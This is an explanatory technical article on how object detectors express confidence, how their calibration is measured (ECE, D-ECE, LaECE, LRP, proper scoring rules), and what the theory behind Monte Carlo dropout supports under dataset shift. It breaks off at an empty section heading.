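# Calibration and uncertainty estimation of object detectors under dataset shift

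## How detectors express confidence, and what calibration and shift mean

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a self-driving car, the software that plans braking and steering uses detections from the camera images, and it may treat a detection scored 0.95 differently from one scored 0.4. This makes sense only if the scores correspond to how often the detector is right, which is called calibration. If a detector is perfectly calibrated, 80% of its detections scored 0.8 are correct.

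Many networks are poorly calibrated even on images much like their training images. The gap between confidence and accuracy often widens under dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it processes in use. Engineers who have to show that a vehicle is safe therefore need to know how far they can rely on the detector's confidence scores.

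### From image to boxes

A typical detector starts with a backbone, a network that turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and larger shapes at each position. The detector then places anchor boxes, a fixed set of starting boxes in several shapes, over these maps. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, describes two designs for the remaining steps. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first runs a small "region proposal network" that gives each anchor an objectness score, an estimate of whether it contains any object. Only anchors that score above a cutoff move on to the second stage, where one output layer scores each remaining region for every class and another shifts and resizes the box to fit. RetinaNet, a single-stage detector, skips the proposals and classifies and adjusts the anchors directly.

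For each class, the network produces a raw number called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. Detectors that treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question instead use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps a single logit z to a number between 0 and 1. The confidence score is usually the highest class score, but some detectors compute it differently. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the score for YOLO, a fast single-stage detector introduced in 2016, as the product of three terms: the probability of the class given an object, the probability of an object, and the IoU of the predicted and true boxes. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A score of 0.6 may therefore represent different quantities in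 different detectors, whether or not they are calibrated.

Several neighbouring anchors usually respond to the same car, so most detectors need a step that removes duplicates. The usual one is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the best box left. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives pseudocode. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) examined a version of Faster R-CNN that uses NMS and a score cutoff to filter 1,000 predictions per image. It also examined DETR, which learns during training to avoid duplicates and always returns 100 predictions. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a recent YOLO model that also works without NMS, unlike versions 8 to 13. Because NMS selects boxes by score, the remaining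 boxes can have different calibration from the network's raw output, and Huseljic and colleagues assessed both.

Many of the remaining boxes have very low scores, so whoever deploys the detector picks an operating threshold and discards every box below it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested such thresholds using the detector YOLOv8x and the driving dataset BDD100K. A threshold they set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28–36% at night. Thresholds set separately for night conditions brought misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

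Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by people. A detection is a true positive if its class matches and its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen limit, often 0.5. Any other detection is a false positive, and a true box without a match is a miss. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The IoU limit is a convention, and changing it can change which detections count as correct. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows a detected car whose box has an IoU of 0.48, which makes it a false positive at a limit of 0.5 even though the car is plainly there. The paper also points out that average precision, the usual accuracy score, is highest with a confidence threshold of zero, so it doesn't help in choosing the threshold for a working system.

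### Calibration, and why a score need not be a probability

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration for a classifier, a network that assigns one class to a whole image. For every p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p must be correct with probability p. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The classifier is overconfident if only 65 are correct and underconfident if 90 are. Well-calibrated scores are not always useful. A detector with 60% precision that scored every box 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help tell correct boxes from incorrect ones.

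Calibrated confidence scores let an operator calculate which boxes to keep. Suppose the operator will accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, so that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of λ. For a box that is real with probability p, the expected loss is λp if the operator drops it and 1 − p if the operator keeps it. The operator should therefore keep the box whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ). Taylor and colleagues build their decision rule on this inequality. With λ = 9, the cutoff is 0.1. If boxes scored 0.1 are real only 4% of the time, the rule keeps them even though dropping them would have a lower expected loss.

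The softmax and sigmoid formulas do not guarantee that scores match real frequencies, so the match has to come from training. Softmax outputs satisfy the axioms of probability, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes, but this only means that they are positive and sum to 1, which is true for any set of logits. The standard training loss, the negative log-likelihood, penalises a network by −log of the probability it gave to the correct class. With unlimited data, the model that minimises this loss is perfectly calibrated. Real networks fall short of this, according to Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, because they may be unable to represent the true probabilities and may overfit, meaning that they fit their training examples too closely. Detectors have a further difficulty because a class score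 describes what is in the box, while the test for correctness also depends on where the box lies.

### The finding that modern classifiers are overconfident

Guo and colleagues tested the standard image classifiers of their day, among them ResNets and DenseNets, on six image datasets, and text classifiers on four document tasks. Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

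ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Take 200 predictions in two bins. In one, 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 80 are right, a gap of 0.10. In the other, 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.075, or 7.5%. (The versions for detectors, D-ECE and LaECE, put precision, or precision combined with box fit, in the place of accuracy.)

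Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The networks differed most on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer ResNet had 16.5%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of natural photographs, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.5%.

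In further experiments, the researchers found that ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1, though they did not claim to have proved that this is the cause. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, as measured by log-likelihood on the same test data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, add that in theoretical work on simpler models, calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added, which makes overfitting alone look like an incomplete explanation.

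Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and worked best on images. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. T is the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data, and the network itself does not change. This reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression are all post-hoc methods, which correct the scores of a finished model.

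Suppose a network produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for car, truck and bus, which give softmax scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing the logits by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and the scores become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The top score falls, but the order of the classes stays the same because dividing by a positive number and exponentiating both preserve order, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the network makes no errors on it, the fit drives T towards zero and makes the scores more extreme.

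Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one prediction, but it can change the order of different boxes. For example, a box with logits 1, 0 and −10 scores 0.73, and a box with logits 2, 0 and 0 scores 0.79. At T = 4, the first box scores 0.54 and the second 0.45. Temperature scaling can therefore change which of a softmax detector's boxes survive a threshold, even if the threshold is adjusted to match. A detector with a single sigmoid score per box does not have this problem, because scaling preserves the order of all box scores.

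Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. They suspected that architecture was a major reason. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the still newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

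Confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy on corrupted images, which made older models worse calibrated but moved the new, underconfident ones closer to calibration. Correcting the scores on clean images removed this benefit. At the highest level of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such models on a skin-lesion dataset, calibration error again rose along with classification error under corruption. They concluded that the earlier robustness came from the training, especially pretraining on vast amounts of similar data. Detector developers commonly take a pretrained classifier as the backbone and train it further on another task, so the original classifier's calibration is weak evidence about the detector's.

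### The shifts a road detector meets

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. That assumption fails in several ways on the road, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) classifies the causes.

Weather and light change how a scene looks without changing the objects in it. For example, fog lowers contrast and darkness hides edges. Sensor faults and differences have a similar effect, through blur, noise, compression or a new camera model. Researchers often imitate both kinds of change with artificial corruptions. ImageNet-C, the test set behind the EVA figure, applies 19 of them, such as fog, snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity.

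Geography changes the mix of objects and their surroundings, as well as their appearance. A change in the mix alone can break calibration. Suppose that in one city, 100 detections scored 0.8 consist of 80 pedestrians and 20 signposts mistaken for pedestrians. In a district with the same signposts but a quarter of the pedestrians, the same detector returns 20 pedestrians and 20 signposts at that score, so it is right only half the time, even though the images are no harder to read. Annotation can shift too, because labelling teams differ in how tightly they draw boxes, which affects which detections count as correct.

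New object types are a harder case. Huseljic and colleagues give the example of a flock of sheep crossing in front of a car whose detector has learned only cars and pedestrians. A softmax over those classes and "background" has to divide a total of 1 among options that are all wrong. They distinguish such out-of-distribution data from shifted data, in which the classes stay roughly the same. We can still check whether scores match frequencies on shifted data, but for the sheep the scores can at best indicate that something is wrong.

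Research in this field often distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a distant figure only a few pixels high, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

### Why a safety case might cite a score

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context, such as a shuttle bus on a fixed route in daylight. No detector is free of errors, but a developer can use confidence scores to argue that the vehicle copes with the errors it can recognise. For example, Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the camera network is unsure whether something blocks the road. This argument holds only if scores drop when detections become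 unreliable in the conditions that the safety case covers, which may include rain and dusk. It also applies only to objects that the detector reports. A missed pedestrian has no box above the threshold, so the car has no score to act on, and Taylor and colleagues observe that nothing at run time indicates the miss.

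## How a detector's calibration is measured

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence scores with how often its answers are right. It suits classifiers, which give one answer per image that is either right or wrong. A detector may return three boxes for one image and forty for the next, and each box must also be in the right place. Objects the detector misses have no score, so any calculation that compares scores with results leaves them out.

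Evaluators also cannot count true negatives, the places where a detector rightly reported nothing. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that an empty image contains no definite number of non-objects. Accuracy therefore has no clear meaning for a detector, so Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) used precision instead in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. They ruled out recall because calibrating against it would require scores for the missed objects.

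Precision in turn depends on the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined images from the everyday-photograph datasets COCO and Pascal VOC and the street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. The original labels left out objects that were plainly visible. If a detector finds an unlabelled car and scores it 0.9, the evaluation counts the detection as a false positive, which makes the detector look overconfident.

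### Comparing confidence with precision

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the ECE with precision in place of accuracy. If D is the set of all detections and D_j the set in bin j, then

D-ECE = Σ_j (|D_j| / |D|) · |conf(D_j) − prec(D_j)|

where conf is the mean confidence in the bin and prec is its precision.

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes. In one bin, 60 boxes have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 48 are correct, so the precision is 0.8 and the gap is 0.10. In the other, 40 boxes have a mean confidence of 0.5 and 22 are correct, so the precision is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

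Kuzucu and colleagues rearranged the formula to find which scores make the error zero. The error is zero when every correct box has a score of 1 and every incorrect box has a score of 0. It is also zero when every box in a bin has a score equal to the bin's precision, because the shortfall on the correct boxes cancels the excess on the incorrect ones.

### Including the fit of the box

Two detectors with the same precision can differ in how tightly their boxes fit, and D-ECE ignores this difference. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) as part of a wider benchmark. It compares confidence with precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes. The calculation runs separately for each of K classes, usually with 25 bins,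 and the results are averaged:

LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_j (|D_j^c| / |D^c|) · |conf(D_j^c) − prec(D_j^c) × IoU(D_j^c)|

Suppose the 100 boxes in the example above belong to one class, and the correct boxes in both bins have a mean IoU of 0.75. The targets fall to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125, the gaps become 0.3 and 0.0875, and the LaECE is 0.215. The second bin is slightly underconfident under D-ECE but overconfident under LaECE. Correcting scores for one measure can therefore make them worse on the other. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected the scores of Deformable DETR on COCO to reduce D-ECE, which fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

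LaECE still has a target of zero for any box below the IoU limit. Kuzucu and colleagues removed the limit to define LaECE0, whose target is the mean IoU of all boxes in the bin, counting boxes that match no object as zero. They also defined LaACE0, which uses no bins and averages the absolute difference between each box's score and its own IoU. The table shows the ideal scores for two detected cars from their paper, with an IoU limit of 0.5 for the first two measures.

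| Measure | What confidence should match | Ideal score at IoU 0.74 | Ideal score at IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | Precision | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | Precision × mean IoU of correct boxes | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE0 | Mean IoU of all boxes | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| LaACE0 | The box's own IoU | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A score that matches IoU also reflects how well the box fits, so it is no longer the probability that the object exists. A score of 0.5 could mean a loose box around a pedestrian who is certainly there, or a tight box that is real half the time. The rule of keeping a box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ) requires the probability that the box is real, so a low LaECE0 does not justify applying the rule to these scores.

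LaACE0 is never smaller than LaECE0, because errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel in LaECE0 but not in LaACE0. For the uncorrected Deformable DETR on COCO, LaACE0 was 27.1% and LaECE0 was 12.7% with 25 bins. LaECE0 rose towards 27.1% as Kuzucu and colleagues increased the number of bins. Binned errors are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins.

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, brought these definitions into one framework. They use a "link function" to turn a measure of overlap, such as IoU, into a degree of correctness Z between 0 and 1. The detector is calibrated if boxes with score s have an average Z of s. A link that jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5 gives the target of D-ECE, and a link that leaves the IoU unchanged gives the target of LaECE0. A user could also choose a ramp, for example one where Z is 0 below an IoU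 of 0.3 and 1 above 0.7.

Their density-based estimator replaces the bins. For each box, it averages the correctness of all the other boxes, giving more weight to those with similar scores, and takes the gap between that average and the box's own score. The mean of these gaps is the estimated calibration error. The estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate, which binned estimates often fail to do, and because it is smooth, developers can use it as a training loss. The computation required grows with the square of the number of boxes. On synthetic data with a known error, D-ECE and the new estimator both came close to the true value with a few thousand points, so the choice of target probably matters more than the estimator.

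### Missed objects and low scores

If the detector in the worked example also missed 30 objects, D-ECE would still be 0.08 and LaECE 0.215, because both formulas average over reported boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues, like Oksuz and colleagues before them, therefore pair calibration error with the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). With N_TP correct boxes, N_FP false positives, N_FN misses and an IoU limit τ,

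LRP = [N_FP + N_FN + Σ (1 − IoU)/(1 − τ)] / (N_TP + N_FP + N_FN)

where the sum runs over the correct boxes. In the example, 70 boxes are correct and 30 are false. With τ = 0.5 and no misses, LRP is (30 + 35)/100 = 0.65. With 30 misses, it is 95/130, or about 0.73.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes averaging over the true objects instead. Its object-level calibration error is the mean per object of the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A missed object receives the maximum penalty. The error therefore includes misses, but a user cannot tell from it alone whether the scores were wrong or the boxes were absent.

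Very low scores distort the average in the other direction. If the detector in the example also returned 100 boxes with a score of 0 that matched nothing, those boxes would be perfectly calibrated and the D-ECE would halve to 0.04. Oksuz and colleagues added such boxes, each one pixel in size, to real outputs on COCO. LaECE fell and average precision did not change. Real detectors also produce similar surplus boxes. ATSS, a single-stage detector, returned 86.4 boxes per image on a set with 7.3 objects per image.

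One recommendation is to discard boxes whose confidence is below the threshold that gives the lowest localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error on validation data. That threshold was about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and each detector then returned about six boxes per image.

### How the evaluation protocol can decide the ranking

Many studies compute D-ECE on boxes scored above 0.3 and average precision on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. Kuzucu and colleagues object that the two metrics are then computed on different sets of detections, and that a deployed system would not necessarily use either set.

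They also showed that the choice of a fixed threshold can reverse a ranking. Among five detectors on COCO, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. A fixed threshold can also distort accuracy comparisons. At 0.5, RS R-CNN led ATSS by about 20 points of average precision, largely because its higher scores let more of its boxes pass the threshold. With a suitable threshold for each detector, it led by 0.8 points of LRP.

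Another practice is to compute the calibration error at ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results, as the COCO benchmark does for average precision. Popordanoska and colleagues did this in some of their experiments. Kuzucu and colleagues give the example of a single box with score p and an IoU of 0.60, judged at limits of 0.50 and 0.75. The box is correct at the first limit, so its error is 1 − p, and incorrect at the second, so its error is p, which makes the average error 0.5 for any score.

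The problem is smaller with many boxes, but it does not disappear. Suppose a bin has a precision of 0.9 at the lower limit and 0.6 at the higher limit. Any mean confidence between 0.6 and 0.9 gives the same average error of 0.15, so the measure cannot show which of those values is best.

Kuzucu and colleagues also criticise studies that fitted post-hoc corrections on a different dataset from the test data. In one of their tests, D-ECE was 14.2% with such a correction and 1.3% when the fitting data matched the test data. The first figure reflects both the quality of the method and the effect of a dataset shift. In their protocol, they use LRP to choose a threshold for each model, measure calibration and accuracy on the same boxes, and use separate in-distribution and shifted test sets.

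Under the protocol, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors tested, found 77.3% of the objects after correction, with 89.9% precision and a mean IoU of 81.2%. Its scores differed from the IoU by 19.3 points on average.

### Badly calibrated subgroups inside a good average

Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.8, and 47 of the 50 large boxes and 33 of the 50 small ones are correct. The overall precision is 0.8 and the D-ECE is zero, even though only 66% of the small boxes are correct. If the detector is then used where 80% of its boxes are small, precision at that score falls to about 0.72, even if precision for each size stays the same.

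Küppers and colleagues designed a box-sensitive D-ECE to reveal such differences. It groups boxes by confidence, position, width and height, and a box's confidence should ideally equal the precision within its group. In one detector, calibration error increased towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road would first appear.

They then corrected the scores of SSD, a single-stage detector, on COCO. With bins that took account of box width and height as well as confidence, SSD's D-ECE was 11.4% before correction. A correction that used confidence alone lowered it only to 10.7%, while the best correction that also used box size lowered it to 4.7%. The confidence-only correction left an ordinary D-ECE, with bins based on confidence alone, of 1.3%, but they warn against comparing errors with different numbers of bins.

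This measure needs a lot of data. Dividing each of five quantities into five ranges gives 3,125 bins, and Küppers and colleagues left out any bin with fewer than eight boxes. The result may therefore exclude rare combinations of size and position.

Subgroup bias also affects accuracy. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) proved that expected average precision is highest when boxes are ranked by their true probability of being correct, assuming detections are independent. In the example above, the large boxes should rank above the small ones, but they have the same score.

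They first tried to correct the bias by grouping the boxes of the detector CenterNet into bins by size and replacing each score with the precision of its bin. This lowered mean average precision (mAP) from 40.1 to 35.7, because boxes in the same bin then had the same score and could no longer be ranked. A smoother correction raised mAP from 40.1 to 40.4. Across nine detectors, the change in mAP on COCO's test set ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.6. Because these effects are so small, the bias is hard to detect from accuracy figures.

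Whether a detector is worse calibrated on small or large objects can depend on the dataset. For Faster R-CNN, Popordanoska and colleagues measured calibration errors of 47.7% on small objects and 30.8% on large ones in Pascal VOC, but 35.7% and 40.8% in COCO. These figures are averages over ten IoU thresholds, so their absolute size is hard to interpret.

D-ECE usually pools all classes, so rare ones have little effect on it. LaECE gives every class equal weight, but the estimate for a class with only a handful of boxes is noisy. Kuzucu and colleagues also leave out classes for which the detector returns no detections. Their best correction left three detectors with a LaECE0 of about 17% on LVIS, which has over 1,000 classes, many of them rare. The same method brought 14 detectors on COCO to between 6.7% and 8.9%.

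For very small objects, a predicted box can fail the IoU test for correctness when it is off by only a pixel or two. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies people in infrared drone images, where the average person covers 0.09% of the picture. If a predicted box of 4 × 12 pixels is off by two pixels across and one down, its IoU is 22/74, or 0.30, and it counts as wrong. The same shift in a 32 × 96 box leaves an IoU of 0.87.

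A proposed similarity measure depends on the size of the shift in pixels and gives 0.87 in both cases. With a required similarity of 0.5, it accepts 83.8% of the detections that have an IoU below 0.5 and no competing person nearby. Lowering the required similarity to 0.3 raises that share to 99.2%. Whether a shift of two pixels matters depends on the application.

Zhang and Su also grouped the images by how clearly people stood out from the background. The least clear group had the best D-ECE (0.0385, compared with 0.0701 and 0.0739 for the others) but the worst score on a version of LaECE that averages within each image first (0.0728, compared with 0.0627 and 0.0617). Low-scoring false positives made up much of that group's detections and lowered its D-ECE. This result comes from one detector and one dataset, but it shows that pooling detections can make a detector appear best calibrated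 in the hardest conditions.

### Measuring uncertainty about the box

Some detectors output a standard deviation for each box coordinate as an estimate of how far off that coordinate may be. The errors are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution. Oksuz and colleagues tested two such versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained with the negative log-likelihood and the other with the energy score. Both losses can also be used to measure the quality of the predicted uncertainty.

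For a coordinate with predicted value μ, standard deviation σ and true value y, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is large when the error is much bigger than σ, and the first term increases with σ, so a detector cannot lower its NLL simply by claiming to be very uncertain. The energy score uses random draws X and X′ from the predicted distribution:

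ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

This is the average distance from a draw to the truth, minus half the average distance between two draws. Lower values are better for both measures. The table gives their values for one box edge that is 4 pixels off.

| Stated standard deviation | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 pixels | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 16 pixels | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Of the three predictions, the one at 4 pixels has the lowest NLL and the lowest energy score. The overconfident prediction has a far worse NLL than the vague one but a better energy score. A few very overconfident boxes can dominate an average NLL, which is a drawback in a noisy benchmark but may be an advantage where false precision is dangerous.

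The miscalibration area measures only calibration. Oksuz and colleagues explain that a calibrated model's p% intervals contain the true value p% of the time, for every p. An evaluator plots the observed share against the stated share and measures the area between the curve and the diagonal. The ideal area is zero, and the area is 0.5 if the intervals never contain the true value. For example, if the observed share is always the square of the stated share, so that 50% intervals contain 25% of the true values and 90% intervals contain 81%, the area is 1/6.

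All of these measures require a ground-truth box for comparison, so evaluators compute them only on matched detections. This excludes false positives and missed objects, and a stricter IoU threshold makes the remaining errors smaller by excluding looser matches.

Probability-based detection quality (PDQ) converts each predicted box into a map of the probability that each pixel belongs to the object. Spatial quality is high if the map gives high probability to pixels in the object and low probability to those outside its true box. Label quality is the probability assigned to the correct class. Each matched pair of a detection and an object scores the square root of the product of these two qualities. PDQ is the sum of these scores divided by the total number of matched pairs, false positives and misses. For example, a pair with qualities of 0.64 and 0.81 scores 0.72. If there is also one false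 positive and one miss, PDQ is 0.72/3, or 0.24. A false positive lowers PDQ by the same amount whether its confidence is 0.05 or 0.95, so PDQ depends on the operating threshold.

### Proper scoring rules and sharpness

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Gilg and colleagues describe the two most common ones, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a box is real with probability 0.7, reporting a confidence of 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.25. NLL and the energy score are proper rules for distributions over box coordinates.

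LaACE0 is not proper for estimating mean IoU. Suppose that, among boxes the detector cannot tell apart, 60% match an object with an IoU of 0.8 and 40% match nothing. Their mean IoU is 0.48. If the detector scores them all 0.48, LaACE0 is 0.384, but if it scores them all 0.8, LaACE0 falls to 0.32. The overconfident score gets the better result because mean absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0.8 here. PDQ can also reward overconfidence. If spatial quality is fixed and the more likely of two classes has a probability of 0.8, the expected PDQ is highest when the detector reports 0.94 for that class.

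Neither D-ECE nor the miscalibration area measures sharpness, which is how concentrated predictions are on particular outcomes. The detector with 60% precision that scores every box 0.6 has a D-ECE of zero, but so does one that scores half its boxes 0.9, with 90% of them right, and the other half 0.3, with 30% right. The second detector lets a planner tell reliable boxes from doubtful ones, and its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first. Similarly, for box coordinates, a model can have a miscalibration area of zero by giving every box the same range of error, even if distant cars are much harder to locate than near ones.

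A proper score combines calibration and sharpness in one number, so it cannot replace a calibration measure. For example, a third detector might score half its boxes 0.85, of which 95% are right, and the other half 0.35, of which 25% are right. Its Brier score is about 0.13, the best of the three, although its D-ECE is 0.10.

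## What the mathematics of dropout, ensembles and learned variance supports

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and learned variance are common ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. Each has a mathematical derivation, but none of these derivations guarantees calibration on shifted inputs, for reasons that differ between the methods. Such a guarantee could support a safety case in conditions where no one has collected and labelled images to measure calibration, because a derivation's conclusion holds wherever its assumptions do.

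### Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout was designed to reduce overfitting. During training, it switches off each unit at random with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network several times, with a new random choice of units each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction. Their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty. If five passes put the left edge of a car at 98, 101, 100, 103 and 98 pixels, the prediction is 100 and the standard deviation across passes is 1.9.

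The justification comes from Bayesian inference, which treats the network's weights w as uncertain. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The data D turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The ideal prediction averages over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and brings q as close to the posterior as it can, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is equivalent to minimising

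−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when the weights fit the data, and the second is small when q stays near the prior. Gal and Ghahramani chose q to be the distribution that dropout produces, in which random columns of each learned weight matrix become zero. The first term then becomes the ordinary training loss under dropout, and the second becomes approximately weight decay. Training a network with dropout and suitable weight decay therefore performs the approximate inference, and each later pass with dropout on draws a sample from q.

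This argument shows that training optimizes for the closest match to the posterior among the distributions dropout can produce, but even that match may be poor.

### The dropout rate and the amount of data

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked through a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their network adds up K weights, drops each with rate d, and learns to predict a set of numbers with mean ȳ. After training, the variance of its output is

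Var = K d (1 − d) ȳ² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. With K = 500 and ȳ = 10, it gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 examples and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.214 at those rates. When they raised the standard deviation of the data from 1 to 10, the measured variances were 0.076 and 0.249. The textbook variance of an estimated mean, σ²/n, rises a hundredfold between these two datasets, from 0.0003 to 0.031, and falls to a quarter with four times the data.

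The variance also grows with ȳ². If a network predicted raw pixel coordinates in this way, an edge at 800 pixels would have four times the standard deviation of an edge at 200, regardless of which was harder to locate. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar scaling in small non-linear networks without a bias term in the last layer. When they restored the bias and trained on a noisy constant, the bias took on the constant's value and the other weights went to zero, so the network showed no uncertainty. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

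Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that, for any architecture, duplicating the whole training set does not change the distribution that dropout learns. This is because training minimises an average loss, which duplication leaves unchanged. A Bayesian model would count the copies as new observations and become more certain. The proof holds weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation reduces it as data accumulate. That adjustment does not solve the problem, because Verdoja and Kyrki's example has no weight decay and its spread still does not shrink.

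Other critics question whether the method is Bayesian at all. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the KL divergence in the original argument is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on separate points, each of which has zero probability under a Gaussian prior. Gal and Ghahramani had avoided this by spreading the probability slightly around each point, while Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had placed the prior on a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches give the same well-defined objective, but left open whether minimising it approximates the posterior well.

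The usual prior for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise, has infinite total mass, and the resulting posterior generally cannot be a probability distribution. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) replaces that prior with another that is consistent with Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) compared dropout with the exact posterior in a model with ten weights. Dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions, and the true function was not among them, so dropout gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout and between 0.8 and 4.2 for five Gaussian approximations. A finite set of functions can still give useful predictions, so the more serious objection is that all 1,024 functions come from one set of learned weights with different entries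 set to zero. Their differences result from the method and do not show which functions are consistent with the data.

### Replies, and what they leave open

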